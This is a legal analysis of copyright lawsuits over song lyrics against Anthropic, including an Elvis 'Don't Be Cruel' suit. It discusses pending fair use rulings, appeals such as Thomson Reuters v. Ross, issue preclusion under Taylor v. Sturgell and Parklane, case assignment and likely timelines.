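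Judge Lee has avoided the fair use question before. When she refused the publishers an injunction in March 2025, she wrote that the "threshold question of fair use remains unsettled", as Brittain (2025) reported for Reuters. She issued that decision four months after the hearing. If she takes as long this time, she will rule around the end of February 2027.

### Has an appeals court ruled on AI training?

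No federal appeals court appears to have decided whether training a generative model on copyrighted text is fair use. The authors' case might have produced such a ruling, but it settled. The Ninth Circuit's September decision in *Doe v. GitHub* did not concern fair use.

The appeal closest to a ruling is probably *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, the case about Westlaw's legal summaries. The trial judge in Delaware rejected Ross's fair use defense in February 2025 and later allowed an immediate appeal. The Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, heard arguments in December 2025. It does not appear to have ruled yet, and EconoTimes's account of the October 21 hearing cites only trial court decisions.

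The music publishers have an interest in that appeal because the trial judge counted harm to a potential market for AI training data against Ross, and they want Judge Lee to count lost training licenses the same way. If the Third Circuit upheld that reasoning, they could cite an appeals court decision in support. But the court also has to decide whether the summaries were original enough for copyright protection, and if they weren't, it could rule for Ross without reaching fair use. Anthropic couldn't use the same argument in the Elvis case, because nobody doubts that the lyrics of "Don't Be Cruel" are original.

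Judge Lee would not have to follow the Third Circuit in any event, since California is in the Ninth.

### If Anthropic wins

A trial judge's opinion sets no binding precedent, even for the same judge in a later case, as the Supreme Court noted in *Camreta v. Greene* (2011). The two 2025 rulings on training came from the same court, but as the law firm Fenwick points out, they disagreed about market dilution.

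A judgment can also prevent a losing party from arguing the same issue again, a rule called issue preclusion. It generally binds only people who took part in the first case. In *Taylor v. Sturgell* (2008), the owner of an antique airplane sued the government for technical documents about it and lost. A friend then sued for the same documents, using the same lawyer. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the first loss did not bind the friend just because the two men wanted the same thing.

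The exceptions include someone who controlled the first lawsuit or who acts as the loser's proxy in the second, but none obviously fits the Elvis plaintiffs. They even have a different lawyer, Richard Busch, from the publishers, whom Oppenheim's firm represents.

Suppose the owners of "Don't Be Cruel" prove that Anthropic copied the lyric twice, once from an open web page to train Claude and once in a songbook from Library Genesis. If Judge Lee has already ruled that training on the publishers' lyrics was fair use, the owners could still argue that training on theirs was not, and could bring their own evidence of harm to the song's market. But they would need a good reason for a different result. If Judge Lee also heard their case, they would probably lose on the web copy.

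A ruling in the first publishers' case could leave the question of the songbook copy open, because that case has no piracy claim. If the owners won only on the songbook, they could still ask for up to $150,000, the same maximum as if they had won on both copies. If they lost on the songbook too, they would get nothing for infringement.

How much an Anthropic victory would cost the Elvis owners therefore depends heavily on how many of their songs are in the pirated books. If they found 40, the maximum infringement award would fall from $41.1 million to $6 million.

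A win for Anthropic in the Ninth Circuit would be much more damaging to the Elvis owners. Every federal trial judge in California would have to follow that court's reading of the law, even if the owners had taken no part in the appeal. The owners would then have to show that their facts differed in a way that mattered.

### If Anthropic loses

Anthropic is a party to the first publishers' case, so if it loses there, the Elvis owners could try to hold it to that ruling. The Supreme Court allowed this in *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979). The Securities and Exchange Commission had proved in court that a company issued a misleading statement to its shareholders, and shareholders who had brought their own suit could use that finding without proving the point again.

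Under the rule, the Elvis owners could benefit if the publishers win without being bound if they lose. The Supreme Court recognized that this could be unfair and left trial judges broad discretion to refuse to apply it.

The first case normally has to reach a final judgment before its rulings can bind Anthropic in another case. If Judge Lee rejected fair use on the current motions, a jury would still have to set damages, and she could change her mind until the case ended. The owners of "Don't Be Cruel" could quote her opinion at once, but they probably couldn't use it to stop Anthropic from arguing fair use against them. Anthropic could also settle before a final judgment, as it did with the authors. A final judgment would generally be binding even while Anthropic appealed, but it would stop being binding if the appeals court reversed it.

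The issue must also be the same in both cases and necessary to the first judgment. The Elvis owners would have a fairly good argument that the purpose of training is the same issue, because Anthropic trained the same models on both sets of songs. Their argument would be much weaker if the judge rejected fair use mainly because Claude had recited all 499 of the publishers' songs. The owners of "Don't Be Cruel" would then first have to show that Claude had recited their song too.

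The Elvis plaintiffs would also have to prove that they own the song and that Anthropic copied it, since a judgment about Katy Perry's "Roar" would not settle either question. If they proved both, and the judge did not let Anthropic argue fair use again, they would win damages for the song, but they would have to prove willfulness to get the top rate.

Anthropic could object that holding it to the loss would be unfair because Judge Alsup had already ruled in its favor on training. *Parklane* gives this objection some support. The Court mentioned a scholar's example of a railroad accident that injures 50 passengers, who all sue separately. If the railroad wins the first 25 cases and loses the next, the other 24 passengers should not win automatically. The Elvis owners would answer that Judge Alsup's ruling was about books, in a case that had no infringing outputs and ended in a settlement.

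*Parklane* also discourages plaintiffs from waiting to see how someone else's case turns out when they could easily have joined it. The Elvis owners filed before any ruling, though suing three years after the publishers looks a little like waiting. Judge Lee probably would not have let new plaintiffs join the publishers' case anyway, since she refused to let the existing ones add a claim.

### One judge or several?

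In an April 2026 order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) described three suits over lyrics as pending before Judge Lee: the two publishers' cases and BMG's. Reservoir has asked for its suit to join them. It is not clear who will hear the Elvis case, and PayAuthors named no judge in its October 28 entry.

Under the court's local rules, a party can ask for two cases to be "related" if they involve much the same parties or events and having separate judges would risk duplicated work or conflicting results. The judge with the earliest case decides, so Judge Lee would probably choose whether to take the Elvis suit. Related cases share a judge, but each keeps its own evidence and judgment. Judge Alsup, who called Anthropic's training "spectacularly" transformative, has retired, so a new suit can't be assigned to him.

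Having one judge would save Anthropic a good deal of work, particularly if she paused the newer suits until she ruled on fair use. In April, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), she paused all three lyrics cases for 90 days, apart from some specified steps, although Anthropic had asked her to pause only the second publishers' case. The publishers had just tried to drop two claims from their first case, and she also had to coordinate the newer cases. The pause moved the fair use hearing from July 15 to October 21.

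Another judge could rule on AI training first. In February, ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) counted more than 80 copyright suits against AI companies and listed several with fair use motions due in the autumn. Those several included cases against OpenAI in New York and against Stability AI and Nvidia in the same California court as the Elvis suit. The deadlines in most of them had already been postponed at least once.

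The next known date in the lyrics suits is February 24, 2027, when Judge Lee is due to hear Anthropic's motion against BMG's claim over Claude's outputs. Anthropic's response to the Elvis complaint may be due by December 22. The judge has no fixed deadline for ruling on fair use.

An appeal would take much longer. In *Doe v. GitHub*, the trial judge allowed an early appeal in September 2024, and the Ninth Circuit decided it two years later. If an appeal in the first publishers' case began in early 2027 and took as long, the Ninth Circuit would rule in early 2029. The Elvis case could reach trial before then.
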